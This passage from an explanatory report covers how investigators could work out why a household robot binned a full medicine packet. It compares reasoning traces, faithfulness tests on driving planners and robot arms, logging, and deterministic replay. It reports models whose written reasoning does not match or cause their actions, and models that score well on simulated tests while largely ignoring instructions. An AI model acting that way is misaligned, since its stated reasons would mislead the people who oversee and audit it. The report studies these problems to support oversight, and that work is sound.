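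A plain VLA can also appear to follow an instruction that has little effect on its movements. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) warn in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that a model may score well in simulated tests by repeating nearly the same movements while largely ignoring changes in an object's appearance or the wording of the task. If a household robot had learned such a routine for small cartons on tables, nothing in the record of that evening would look unusual.

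### Reasoning in vectors

Other models have an intermediate step between seeing and moving, but it consists of vectors. One reason to use vectors is speed. A language model writes one word fragment at a time, and while it writes, the robot either waits or acts on an older plan. Wu, Matsushima and Ota note that earlier work on planning in vectors emphasized efficiency, but they have another reason for avoiding words. A sentence such as "first complete subtask 1" describes a goal that takes many movements to reach, so it gives little help in choosing the next one. Words are also poor at conveying the exact geometry that a hand needs.

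The model computes a small set of vectors, called continuous thoughts, from the camera images and the instruction. It computes them one after another, so each can build on the ones before. An encoder converts them into codes, and training pushes the codes towards a standard bell curve, which gives different copies of the model a common space for them. A decoder then converts the codes into the form that the movement part of the network uses. That part computes the next stretch of movement in chunks and uses the same thoughts for every chunk.

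The training loss has three terms:

L = L_fm + L_wae + λ · L_verify

The first measures errors in the predicted movements. The second keeps the codes in their common space and penalises information lost in encoding. For the third, a second copy of the model, whose weights are a running average of the original's, has to predict the correct movements with the help of the codes. The codes must therefore be useful to a network other than the one that produced them.

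The share of subtasks completed was 40.4% higher than with π0.5, an established VLA, on one real robot and 26.3% higher on another. In simulated tests with altered scenes and instructions, the average score rose from 58 to 64. Gains like these give developers a reason to use vectors even if a text trace would be easier to inspect.

A manufacturer could store the codes with a time stamp, as it could store sentences. The woman's daughter could do nothing with them, but an investigator with the same version of the model could feed the codes from 18:04 into a copy and see which movements followed. The investigator could also compare them with codes from other evenings, when the robot had correctly thrown away an empty packet or left a full one alone. Wu and colleagues made this kind of comparison by plotting the thoughts from pairs of instructions that started from the same scene, with five runs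 for each.

If the codes from 18:04 resembled those from the evenings with empty packets, that would be some evidence that the model had misidentified the full packet as empty. The evidence would rest only on similarity, because the method does not guarantee that any particular number stands for "empty". The movement part of the network also receives the images and the instruction directly, so even a complete translation of the codes might not fully explain the robot's movement.

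### When a person is steering

During remote operation, the reasoning takes place in the operator's head, and the robot receives only the resulting movements. The record could hold the session times, the operator's identity, the movements of the hand controllers and any conversation with the owner. It should also include the video as it appeared in the operator's headset, because a poor connection could have blurred the label on the carton or delayed the picture.

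An investigator can ask the operator why the packet went in the bin, and the operator may remember that it felt light or that its flap was open. Like any after-the-fact explanation, this answer may be mistaken, and an operator who fears dismissal has a motive to slant it. The investigator also can't rerun the operator's decision with one detail of the scene changed. A company that wanted better evidence could require operators to say their reason aloud before throwing anything away, which would produce a kind of reasoning trace at the moment of the decision.

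### One sentence for many movements

In the designs that produce text, the robot issues movement commands far more often than it writes. At Figure's rate of 200 sets of joint targets a second, the robot would produce 1,800 sets in the nine seconds that the gripper held the packet, and the record might contain a single sentence for all of them.

These robots write less often than they move, partly because writing takes time and they cannot stop moving for every word. The goal also changes more slowly than the movement, since "put the packet in the bin" remains the right description from the table to the bin. Training reinforces this, because annotators write one sentence per step. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, each step of the movement model corresponds to a few seconds of motion, although the model can add finer descriptions such as "close the gripper". The VLA in *Do What You Say* itself determines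 when to write, by producing one marker before text and another before movements. It keeps moving until it produces the text marker again. The model of Wu, Matsushima and Ota uses vectors instead of text, but it also computes its thoughts only once for a whole stretch of movement.

A sentence can therefore be out of date by the time the robot acts on it. If an empty carton had been on the table when the model wrote its sentence, and the woman had then picked it up, the sentence would no longer have been true when the gripper closed on the only carton left. Google DeepMind met a related problem when it tested whether models can tell that a step is finished. It ran them five times a second on recorded robot video and used the latest answer available at each frame. Slow models often gave answers that no longer matched the scene.

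The planner can also write a sentence before the robot starts the movement it describes. Clubic describes how, with the planner released in July 2026, the robot keeps moving while the planner works on the next step. If the log is sorted only by time, a sentence about the packet may appear beside the movement that put down a cushion. To match sentences to movements, the manufacturer would have to store with every sentence the camera image it was based on, the time the model finished writing it, and the first and last movement commands issued under it.

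| Design | Readable output | What stays unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic plan | Named steps with objects, arms and times, and verdicts on their success | What in the camera image led to a label such as "empty" |
| Language model directing a movement model | Commands, lookups, judgements that a step is complete, and sometimes points in the image | Why the arm moved as it did under a command |
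| VLA with embodied chain-of-thought | The next step, and in some formats the visible objects and a reason | How far the text influenced the movement, and what changed between sentences |
| VLA without a trace | Only the instruction it received | Any goal or reason |
| VLA that reasons in vectors | None, though a copy of the model can use the stored numbers | What the numbers mean in words |
| Remote operation | Session times, the operator's identity, and any recorded speech | The operator's reasons, unless the operator states them |

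## Whether the recorded reasoning is what caused the action

A robot's written reasoning may not be what caused its action, even when the text comes before the movement and agrees with it. For example, a robot might write "The empty packet goes in the bin" and then bin the packet. But the part of the network that moves the arm usually receives the camera images as well as the text, so it might have binned the packet whatever the text was. Researchers have begun to test how much such text affects actions, mostly on driving models and simulated robot arms. No published test seems to cover a humanoid working in a home.

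### Two routes from the camera to the arm

Let o be what the robot observes (its camera images and the instruction), z the reasoning trace and a the action. For a model that writes before it moves, the probability of a particular trace and action together is

p(a, z | o) = p(z | o) · p(a | z, o)

The factor p(z | o) is the probability that the model writes trace z when it observes scene o, and p(a | z, o) is the probability that it then makes movement a, given both the trace and the scene. Because o appears in both factors, the scene can affect the movement either through the trace or directly.

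At one extreme, p(a | z, o) equals p(a | o) for every possible trace, so the arm would act the same way even if the trace were replaced with unrelated text. At the other extreme, p(a | z, o) equals p(a | z), so the scene affects the arm only through what the model has written.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, reserve the word "faithful" for a model in which everything passes through the text. They work with a driving planner whose trace has three parts: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification for the manoeuvre (z₂) and the name of the manoeuvre (z₃), such as "yield". In a strictly faithful planner, each part depends only on the part before it:

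p(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

No household robot could meet this standard with a one-line trace. The sentence about the packet doesn't say where the packet is, so the arm has to get that from the image. An investigator can accept a weaker standard, under which the choice of object and destination should pass through the text but the camera can guide the arm. A trace that included the packet's coordinates would come closer to the strict standard, because the arm would need less information directly from the image.

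Reasoning can also improve a robot's performance without being faithful. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's driving model, on 200 scenes. One had been trained only to imitate annotated drives, and the other had also been trained with rewards. The rewarded version often planned a better path even when an annotator found its written reasoning unchanged or worse. So although Google DeepMind found that its robots get further through tasks with their thinking mode on, this doesn't show that their traces explain their movements.

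### Changing the trace, or comparing its parts

To test whether the recorded reasoning caused the action, an investigator replaces the trace z with a different trace, z′, and keeps everything else the same. The notation for this in causal analysis is do(z = z′). If the trace influences the action, the action should change to fit z′. Foutter and colleagues give the example of replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right". A faithful planner then has to turn right, with no remaining influence from the scene to keep it in its lane. Like any rerun, this test requires a working copy of the model as well as the record.

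An investigator can run a consistency test using only the record. They take pairs of entries, such as the camera image and the scene description, and decide whether the two agree. The record passes only if every pair does.

A trace must be consistent to be faithful in the strict sense. If each part really follows from the part before it, and the judge makes no mistakes, every pair will agree. A contradiction therefore shows that some part did not follow from the one before it.

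However, recorded reasoning can be consistent with an action without having caused it. Two robots might each throw away a full carton. In one, the network misread the picture, wrote that the carton was empty, and moved the arm because of that sentence. The other bins any small carton and separately writes a sentence like those in its training text. The two records could be identical, so a reader who checks whether the sentence agrees with the movement could not tell which robot acted on its sentence.

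### Five checks on a driving planner

Foutter and colleagues trained planners on driving scenes from the United States, then tested them for consistency on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Their five checks compare the scene description with the camera image, the justification with the scene, the manoeuvre with the justification, and the planned path with both the manoeuvre and the justification. The table gives the percentage of traces that passed each check. All the planners began with imitation training, and four then received further training with different rewards.

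| Training | Description fits image | Justification fits scene | Manoeuvre fits justification | Path fits manoeuvre | Path fits justification | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 48.0 | 68.5 | 95.1 | 60.1 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Reward for path accuracy | 51.7 | 72.7 | 95.5 | 73.6 | 59.1 | 43.4 |
| Reward for matching reference reasoning | 76.9 | 89.9 | 97.4 | 78.3 | 64.8 | 57.5 |
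| Reward for a path that depends on the trace | 55.6 | 75.5 | 95.6 | 73.4 | 58.3 | 43.9 |
| Reward for consistency | 69.2 | 86.4 | 97.3 | 82.5 | 71.1 | 61.4 |

After imitation training, the named manoeuvre matched the written justification in 95% of cases, but fewer than half of the descriptions matched the image and fewer than half of the justifications matched the path. Someone who read such a trace without the images and motor data could check only whether the manoeuvre matched the justification, which was the most reliable of the three matches.

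A reward for path accuracy raised the share of traces that passed all five checks from 27.7% to 43.4% and cut the error in the planned path by about a third. A reward for consistency raised the share to 61.4%, which still left contradictions in nearly four traces in ten. The path error was about 4% larger than under the accuracy reward.

The planner with a reward for dependence shows how much the results of the two kinds of test can differ. Its reward was high when its planned path was more probable after its own trace than after a trace for a different manoeuvre. This nearly trains a model to pass the causal test, yet the planner's consistency was hardly better than with the accuracy reward. A model can rely on its trace even when the trace describes the road wrongly. However, the results don't show how much the planner's reliance on its trace grew.

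Google's Gemini model judged all these traces. It had also labelled 40,000 examples on which the researchers trained Pinocchio, a smaller model that assigned the consistency reward. The training therefore favoured traces that Gemini tends to accept, so the 61.4% may overstate the gain. When the researchers checked Gemini against four human annotators on 100 traces, it agreed with the majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. The annotators often disagreed with each other about whether a description fitted an image.

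### Sixty-six inserted hazards

The same team also changed the scene instead of the text. They used Gemini to add a hazard to each of 66 driving images, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle coming the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. A planner passed on text if its trace identified the hazard and stated an appropriate response, and on movement if its path changed accordingly. A third score required the text, path and hazard to be consistent with each other.

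The planner trained for consistency did best, but it met the combined standard in only 5 of 66 scenes (7.6%). The planner trained for path accuracy met it in 3. Alpamayo 1.5, the most recent version of NVIDIA's model in the comparison, scored 4.6%, or about 3 scenes. The paper's claim of a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo is based on a difference of two scenes.

The consistency-trained planner changed its path appropriately in 21 scenes but described the hazard properly in only 12. In at least nine scenes, the path therefore responded to something that the text had missed or described only vaguely. This would be expected if part of the response took the direct route from image to movement.

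In other mismatches, the text was more cautious than the planned path. When a cyclist appeared on the road, the accuracy-trained planner's text called for slowing down, but its planned path sped up. Alpamayo's text called for yielding, and its path steered without braking.

Foutter and colleagues treat the hazard scores as a rough indication because none of the planners had seen AI-generated images in training. The planners also proposed paths without driving them, so errors could not build up over time. The researchers concede that even a fully consistent trace may have played no part in producing the action.

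### A robot arm with its sentences replaced

A test on a robot arm is more informative about household robots than a test on a car. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated arm and writes a new reasoning trace before every ten steps of movement. They ran the same 100 episodes repeatedly, each time giving a different text to the part of the model that moves the arm.

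| Text given to the model | Tasks completed | Gripper commands that differed from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Its own trace | 86% | – |
| A correct trace | 89% | 19.1% |
| Reversed claims about whether the hand holds something | 87% | 26.7% |
| Changed object identities | 87% | 25.8% |
| Reversed spatial claims | 88% | 24.2% |
| Reversed actions, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% | 18.8% |
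| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| No text | 91% | 18.6% |

If the arm had been following its text, reversing "grasp" and "release" should have made most tasks fail. Instead, the success rate rose slightly, though no row differed from the original by a statistically significant amount. With only 100 episodes, the test could have missed a real effect of up to about ten percentage points.

The gripper commands changed in roughly 20–25% of cases, so the text had some influence. But it didn't move the arm in the direction the new text described. Reversing the action in the text changed fewer commands than replacing it with gibberish did, and no version of the text measurably changed how close the hand came to its target. Some of the changed commands may also have resulted from earlier changes, since a slightly different hand movement creates a different situation at the next step.

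Karnik and colleagues also compared the model's unaltered traces with the movement of the fingers. About 81% of the traces stated an intention to grasp or release something. The fingers moved accordingly in 9.0% of these cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved no more than two millimetres in the remaining 76.1%. Some of the cases without movement may be harmless, since a hand still on its way to an object does not need to close yet. The opposite movements are harder to explain as harmless. When the trace stated an intention to release an object, the fingers closed nearly three times as often as they opened.

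The researchers then improved the text without changing the model that moved the arm. A second model estimated, word by word, whether a trace was likely to contain a mistake and steered it towards a better one. The share of correct claims about whether the hand was holding something rose from 69% to 90%. Task success over 1,509 episodes barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%. The improved text turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, much as an arbitrary disturbance might have done.

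These results would make a DeepThinkVLA trace weak evidence about why a gripper closed. But *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model's success did depend on the content of its trace in tasks where language alone determines the goal. A model may need its text only when the picture doesn't determine what to do. Tidying a table probably lies in between, because the picture shows the carton but may not show whether it is rubbish.

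### A driving model that did respond to its text

Karnik and colleagues got a different result when they applied the same method to Alpamayo 1.5. In one scene, the model's text relied on a green light for traffic going straight, although the car was turning left and faced a yellow arrow. When the researchers replaced it with text that mentioned the arrow and called for a stop, the planned speed fell, and the path's error dropped from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

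They also let the model drive in simulation on 300 clips where it had strayed far from the correct path. Steering its text towards more accurate statements reduced the number of clips with a collision from 46 to 32. Since the researchers had picked these clips for the model's large errors, a repeat run might have looked better by chance. But chance is a weaker explanation for the drop in collisions, because choosing the best of four unsteered traces left the number at 46. Over all 888 clips, the collision rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which was not statistically significant.

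The measurements of braking are less convincing. On the difficult clips, the number of statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total speed change after them went from −8.4 to −24.0 metres per second. If these totals are simple sums, the car slowed by an average of only three or four millimetres per second after each statement, too little for a passenger to notice.

Alpamayo 1.5 is also the model that generated text calling for it to yield to a cyclist, but a path with no braking. The two findings are compatible because changing the text can improve a model's driving on average even if a particular trace doesn't match what the car did. An investigator could use a manufacturer's test results to judge how much the model generally relies on its text, but would still have to examine the particular trace and events from the evening of the tablets. Results from one model also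 can't replace tests of another, since Alpamayo and DeepThinkVLA behaved so differently.

### Right plans and wrong movements

A robot can also write a correct plan but fail to carry it out. In *Do What You Say*, Wu and colleagues found that their model's written plans for familiar simulated tasks were 100% accurate. Most failures happened because the robot's movements did not carry out the plan. In one example, the model planned to pick up a can of soup, but the arm picked up the cream cheese.

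The researchers call this a lack of faithfulness, by which they mean that the result of the movement doesn't match the plan, whether or not the plan caused the movement. Their definition would count a robot as faithful if it ignored its text and happened to put the right object in the right place, and as unfaithful if it tried to follow its text but dropped the object. In the tablet case, their measure would register that the wrong carton went into the bin, but it could not establish whether the sentence caused the arm to put it there.

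The proposed remedy, SEAL, still makes the text a cause of what the robot does. For each written step, the model proposes up to ten sequences of movements. A simulator predicts how each would end, and a separate AI model compares the predicted final image with the plan. The robot executes the first sequence that passes. Even if the text had no effect on which movements the network proposed, it would still determine which of them the arm carried out.

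On familiar tasks, SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of trials. With a changed camera viewpoint and background, this fell to 45%, still over 17 percentage points better than the next-best method. SEAL can't help if all ten proposals are bad, and the checking model sometimes misjudges fine contact between gripper and object. The trials all took place in simulation, where outcomes are easy to predict. A robot in a living room would need a learned model or a detailed digital copy of the room to predict them.

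A record from such a robot should include the rejected proposals, their predicted final images and the verdicts. If it showed that the checking model had accepted an image of the full carton in the bin as fulfilling "put the empty packet in the bin", the investigator could identify the mistake and the program that made it, which the sentence alone would not reveal.

### Text that arrives late

Generating a robot's written reasoning faster can weaken the link between the trace and the movement. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) speeds up a model that took about five seconds per step to reason and move in simulation. Much of the model's text hardly changed between steps, and on average only 8.4% of the written plan was new each time. The method therefore reuses old text and generates the parts of the trace in parallel. Its fastest version also lets the arm move while the model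 is still updating the text in the background, and takes about 0.7 seconds per step.

To find out whether the movement still depended on the reasoning, they interrupted it. The model had to choose an action after writing only the first i parts of its trace, and the researchers compared this action, Aᵢ, with the action A that it chose after the complete trace:

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

The double bars with the subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute differences between the components of the two actions. A large value means that the missing parts of the trace would have changed the movement. If the value is near zero, the movement was in effect determined before the model wrote the rest.

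The parallel version scored about as high as the original model for most parts of the trace. The version that moved without waiting generally scored lower, and Duan and colleagues suspect that the growing delay between text and movement is responsible. All versions scored notably low when the model had written no reasoning, meaning that its movement without a trace was close to its movement with a complete one. The researchers attribute this to having built on an earlier VLA that had learned to act without writing out its reasoning.

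The results for DeepThinkVLA clearly show a limitation of this measure. It measures how much the action changes when text is missing, but not whether the text changes the action in a sensible direction, so a model that responded erratically to its own text would score high.

The fastest version also completed more tasks than the original (70% against 64% on a real arm), so a manufacturer has good reasons to adopt something like it. An arm running such a version may have acted on a mixture of old and new text, so an investigator's causal test has to use the text the arm had at 18:04, which may differ from the newest sentence in the log.

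### What an unreliable trace can still show

Research on text-only language models gives similar reasons for caution. Foutter and colleagues cite two results from 2025. Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning in realistic use, and Zaman and Srivastava found that many measures of faithfulness are poor tools for diagnosing what caused an answer. Trinh and colleagues describe work by Shiromani and Richter on software that reads reasoning traces to detect problems. The software's performance collapsed on the very inputs where no other safeguard was left.

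Emmons and colleagues make a serious counterargument. As Trinh and colleagues summarise it, if a model can't solve a task without writing out its steps, the steps that matter have to appear in the text. In their experiments, forcing a wrong step into the trace changed the final answer to match. On such tasks, a trace can be good evidence of what caused the answer, even though models write unfaithful traces elsewhere.

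How much this helps depends on the task. Plain VLAs can pick up a carton without written reasoning. Keeping track of a long chore may require it, and the model that Wu and colleagues trained does this with a written list of completed steps. If the image doesn't show that the robot has already checked a drawer, the text may be the only record of it. If the robot then skipped or repeated a step, a false entry in the list would be a plausible cause.

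Even a sentence that didn't cause the movement can help to decide between explanations. Its weight depends on how much more likely the model was to write it under one explanation than under another. For causes (a), a full packet mistaken for an empty one, and (c), a habit of binning any small carton, the rule is

odds of (a) against (c) after reading the sentence = odds before × p(sentence | a) / p(sentence | c)

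Suppose the robot would write "empty packet" in 95 of 100 cases under (a) and in 80 of 100 under (c), because its training text usually described binned cartons as empty. The ratio is about 1.2, so the sentence is almost worthless as evidence. If the robot usually wrote just "the packet goes in the bin" under (c) and mentioned emptiness in only 10 of 100 cases, the ratio would be 9.5. To help estimate these figures, an investigator could check records from other evenings to see what the robot wrote when it binned cartons that were plainly full or plainly not packets of medicine.

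### Testing the tablet record

Consistency checks come first because they need only the record. If the image from before the grasp shows two cartons, one of them empty, and the commanded path led to the full one, the text matched the image but not the movement. That points to (b), in which the model correctly identified the empty carton but the arm took the other. The example of the soup and the cream cheese shows that such a fault can arise inside the network, even if the fingers don't slip.

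If the image shows a single, full carton, the text describes the image wrongly, and both (a) and (c) remain possible. Finding a false description does not show that it affected the action, because false descriptions are not rare. In the driving tests, more than half of the descriptions did not match the image after imitation training.

Rerunning the model with a changed picture or sentence can help to separate (a) from (c). Another possibility is that the network misread the picture as showing an empty carton, and that this misreading produced the sentence and the movement separately. The sentence would then correctly explain the movement without having caused it. The table shows what the arm should do in each case.

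| Picture fed in | Sentence fed in | The sentence moved the arm | A misread picture produced both | The robot bins any small carton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it was at 18:04 | "The full packet stays on the table" | Leaves it | Bins it | Bins it |
| A visibly full carton | "The empty packet goes in the bin" | Bins it | Leaves it | Bins it |
| A visibly full carton | Whatever the model now writes | Leaves it | Leaves it | Bins it |

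Changing only the sentence in the trace would give the same result whether the robot misread the picture or bins every small carton, so an investigator who did only that might wrongly dismiss the trace as irrelevant. Changing the picture distinguishes the two cases. A trace that merely shares its cause with the movement is unfaithful by the strict definition, but it still correctly explains why the tablets went in the bin.

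For (b), the investigator can swap the two cartons in the picture and leave the sentence unchanged. If the arm then goes to the other side of the table, it is following the object, though possibly the wrong one. If it still goes to the same spot, it has probably learned a place instead of an object.

A robot may follow its sentence in some runs and the picture in others, so the investigator needs many runs of each combination. The altered inputs must also resemble what the model normally receives. A photograph of a full carton on the same table is better than an image with the carton painted in, and the new sentence should match the model's usual style and length. The test should also include runs with gibberish in place of the sentence. Gibberish changed more than a fifth of DeepThinkVLA's gripper commands, so one run in which the arm leaves the carton alone after a new sentence proves very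 little. The sentence counts as a cause only if the arm leaves the carton clearly more often after "The full packet stays on the table" than after gibberish of the same length.

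## Storing the record, replaying it and protecting it from alteration

To rerun the robot's decision about the tablets, an investigator needs the camera images from around 18:04, a working copy of the model, and good reason to believe that nobody has changed either since. Images take up much more storage than text, so a record designed to save space would keep the sentence about the empty packet but omit the images that could show whether it was true.

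### A day of recording in bytes

The table shows roughly how much space different parts of the record need, for a robot that records around the clock and for one that records only during two hours of chores.

| Data | Assumption | 24 hours | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 300 bytes a second | 26 MB | 2.2 MB |
| Still images | One image of 307,200 bytes every 10 seconds | 2.65 GB | 0.22 GB |
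| Joint positions | 64,000 bytes a second | 5.5 GB | 0.46 GB |
| Compressed video | Three cameras at 4 Mbit/s each | 130 GB | 10.8 GB |
| Uncompressed video | One camera at 26.5 MB a second | 2.3 TB | 190 GB |

The figure of 300 bytes a second for the trace is generous. The sentence about the packet has 33 characters, so there is room for several fields of reasoning and the output of a separate planner. The figure for the joint data is based on 40 joints, with a commanded and an actual position for each, stored as four-byte numbers and recorded 200 times a second.

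The size and interval of the still images come from an example in the draft standard by Winfield and colleagues. The size in bytes equals the number of pixels in a 640 by 480 image, and a compressed JPEG would usually be smaller. But the draft encodes images as hexadecimal text, which uses two characters per byte and would double the daily total to 5.3 GB.

The figure for uncompressed video is based on measurements in *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (Fernández-Becerra, González-Santamarta and colleagues, 2024), which recorded a simulated wheeled robot in a simulated hospital. The robot's single camera produced about 96% of the data. Maps, laser scans, positions and motor commands together came to about 1.1 MB a second.

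At these rates, compressed video takes up 5,000 times as much space as the trace. After a year of recording two hours a day, the trace would fill less than 1 GB and the video almost 4 TB.

### Ways to keep less

The simplest way to save storage is to overwrite the oldest data. A robot that recorded compressed video continuously would need about 75 GB to still have the images from 18:04 at eight o'clock the next morning. That is manageable, but the woman noticed the loss quickly only because her next dose was due. If the robot had thrown away a spare packet, she might not have noticed until a week later, and a week of continuous video takes about 900 GB. Recording only during the robot's two hours of daily chores would reduce that to 76 GB.

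A manufacturer can also save data only around a triggering event. A collision trigger like a car's would miss the tablets, so the closing of the gripper would be a better trigger. If the robot saved three seconds of video before each grasp and three seconds after, each grasp would take 9 MB, and 200 grasps a day would take 1.8 GB. The robot would need to keep a short buffer of recent video at all times to capture the seconds before a grasp.

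This trigger can also miss evidence. The head camera might have had its only clear view of an empty carton a minute before the grasp. The robot can also do harm without grasping anything, for example by knocking over a vase with its elbow or failing to call for help when somebody falls. A trigger based on the model's own words, such as "bin", would use even less storage but would depend on the output being investigated. If the model wrote "laundry basket" and the packet ended up there, the recorder would save nothing.

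Lower resolution saves space but loses detail. If an image 640 pixels wide covers 1.5 metres of table, each pixel represents about 2.3 millimetres. A carton 24 millimetres thick would be about ten pixels across, but letters two millimetres high would be smaller than a pixel. An investigator could count the cartons but not read their labels, which the woman might prefer.

Compression also changes the values of individual pixels, so a model rerun on compressed images does not receive quite the same input. The manufacturer can avoid this by saving the exact images the model used, which may be far fewer than the camera took. In the tabletop robot system described in *Retriever* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the wrist cameras produce 30 images a second, but the model that moves the arms runs only about twice a second and takes the latest image each time. If a household model did the same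 with three cameras and shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels, the uncompressed images would take about 0.9 MB a second, which is less than the compressed video. A person looking for an open flap would still want a sharper picture than an image of that size provides.

### Bags and what they leave out

Many robot developers already have recording software. Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2) is a widely used set of libraries and tools that lets the separate programs in a robot exchange messages. Each program, or node, publishes its messages on named channels called topics. One topic might carry camera images and another might carry motor commands. A ROS bag is a file that stores the messages from selected topics, along with their times. Developers can later play the file back to send the same messages to other programs.

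Fernández-Becerra and colleagues selected 15 topics for their bags, including the map, the planned path, the camera, the speed commands and the status of each step in the robot's navigation plan. For the tablets, an investigator would also want topics for the reasoning trace, the model version and changes of control. A bag contains only what the nodes publish, so it won't include a vector that a model passes between its layers inside a single program unless a developer writes code to publish it.

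MCAP, an open file format for time-stamped messages, works with ROS 2 and other robot software. Zhao and colleagues point out that recorded streams can be stored in MCAP and fed back into a robot's programs, but that exact replay needs more than this. The file shows when each message was sent, but not necessarily which messages a program had received when it made a decision.

Suppose the camera sent images at 18:04:10.43, 10.47 and 10.50, and the model began its next decision just after the third. If the computer was busy, the third image may have arrived too late and the model may have used the second. An investigator who picks the latest image by its time stamp would then rerun the decision with the wrong image. This usually won't matter, but it could if the robot's hand was moving in front of the carton.

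### What an exact replay needs

For an exact replay, the record and the manufacturer's archive together have to supply:

- the exact version of the model and of the software that runs it
- its settings, including whether its thinking mode was on
- the whole prompt, with any hidden instructions and the text the model had already written
- the images and sensor readings that the model actually used
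- the random numbers it drew, or the seed from which software can generate them again
- the times at which each program ran and at which its output took effect

Zhao and colleagues prove that a system built according to their rules will produce the same sequence of outputs in every replay if the log fixes the conditions of the original run. Each program must always give the same output for the same inputs and internal state, and the rules for choosing inputs must not involve randomness. The programs must also start from the same internal state as in the original run. The log must include what the system did when a program fell behind, such as reusing an old image or skipping a step. Zhao and colleagues also record when a person takes over the robot, when the takeover ends and which of the robot's actions it replaces. This information is needed to test cause (d), that a remote operator had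 control.

A robot's programs run at the same time, so timing can affect what they do. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) explains that ROS 2 handles messages in an order that depends on when they arrive, and that a slow task can delay a timer. Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues (2026), in *One Behavior, Out of Order*, note that an application can therefore behave differently on different runs or machines even with the same inputs. Their remedy makes every program read its inputs and write its outputs at times fixed in advance.

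Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the effect by running the same simulation of a bouncing ball 100 times and randomly delaying some of the messages. When the programs used whatever message had arrived most recently, each run produced a different sequence of events. When Retriever's rules fixed the input times, all 100 runs were identical. The delays were artificial, so the test doesn't show how often a real ROS 2 robot would diverge.

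Software often picks a language model's next word fragment, or token, at random, using probabilities the model assigns. Many models that generate movements also use randomness, starting from random noise and refining it into a sequence of motions. *Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) reports that most of these models draw fresh noise every time they compute a new stretch of movement. If the record doesn't include the noise or its seed, a rerun might send the arm to the other carton by chance.

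A seed takes only a few bytes to store. If the manufacturer didn't save it, the investigator can run the decision many times and count the outcomes. If the arm goes to the full carton in 97 of 100 runs, random variation is a poor explanation for the original choice. If it does so in 3 of 100, the robot may have drawn an unlucky number at 18:04, but the investigator could not confirm this, since a wrong image or a missing setting would also make the original outcome look rare.

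Even in a perfect replay, the recorded images soon stop matching the robot's actions once the investigator changes something. If the changed sentence makes the arm leave the carton alone, for example, the next recorded image still shows the gripper closing around it. Recorded images can therefore test only one decision and the brief movement that follows. To see what the robot would have done after that, the investigator needs a simulator or a real robot in a similar room.

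### Identical inputs, different outputs

A model can give different outputs for identical inputs even when the software always picks the most probable token instead of choosing at random. This happens because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,230 and 4 first, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds up to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the last few.

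Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of additions changes between runs. A server processes requests from several users in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the chip divides up its sums. A user who sends the same request twice can therefore get different answers, depending on how many other requests the server is handling.

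Thinking Machines Lab sent a large language model the same request 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed processing. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 seconds with an improved version.

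Other conditions besides batch size also matter. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also varied the type and number of chips. Across 12 combinations, one small reasoning model's score on a set of mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The differences almost vanished when the model ran with 32-bit numbers instead of a common 16-bit format. The paper also proposes a compromise that stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32.

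Small rounding differences matter most when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another configuration, "have" became more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%, and such a switch can change everything the model writes afterwards.

If the robot's model had been equally close to a tie between "empty" and "full", a rerun might produce the opposite sentence. An investigator who saw only the two sentences might suspect that someone had altered the record. The probabilities would show that the model was nearly undecided about the packet, which is more useful to know than either sentence. Storing the few most probable tokens with their probabilities would make the trace several times larger, but still far smaller than the video.

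Developers now have several ways to make outputs repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, software that many companies use to run language models. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes another method. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed makes the random draws repeatable but doesn't remove rounding differences, so an exact replay needs both a seed and software that prevents those differences.

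The output of a model on the robot's own computer should be easier to reproduce, because the model doesn't process other users' requests in the same batch. Trinh and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA on a simulated arm and got byte-for-byte identical output every time they repeated a run with the model always choosing the most probable token. This may not hold on another machine, because the same calculation can give a different result on a different chip or software version, as Thinking Machines Lab warns. An investigator would do best to use the same type of onboard computer, with the software that was installed at the time.

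### After an update, or in the cloud

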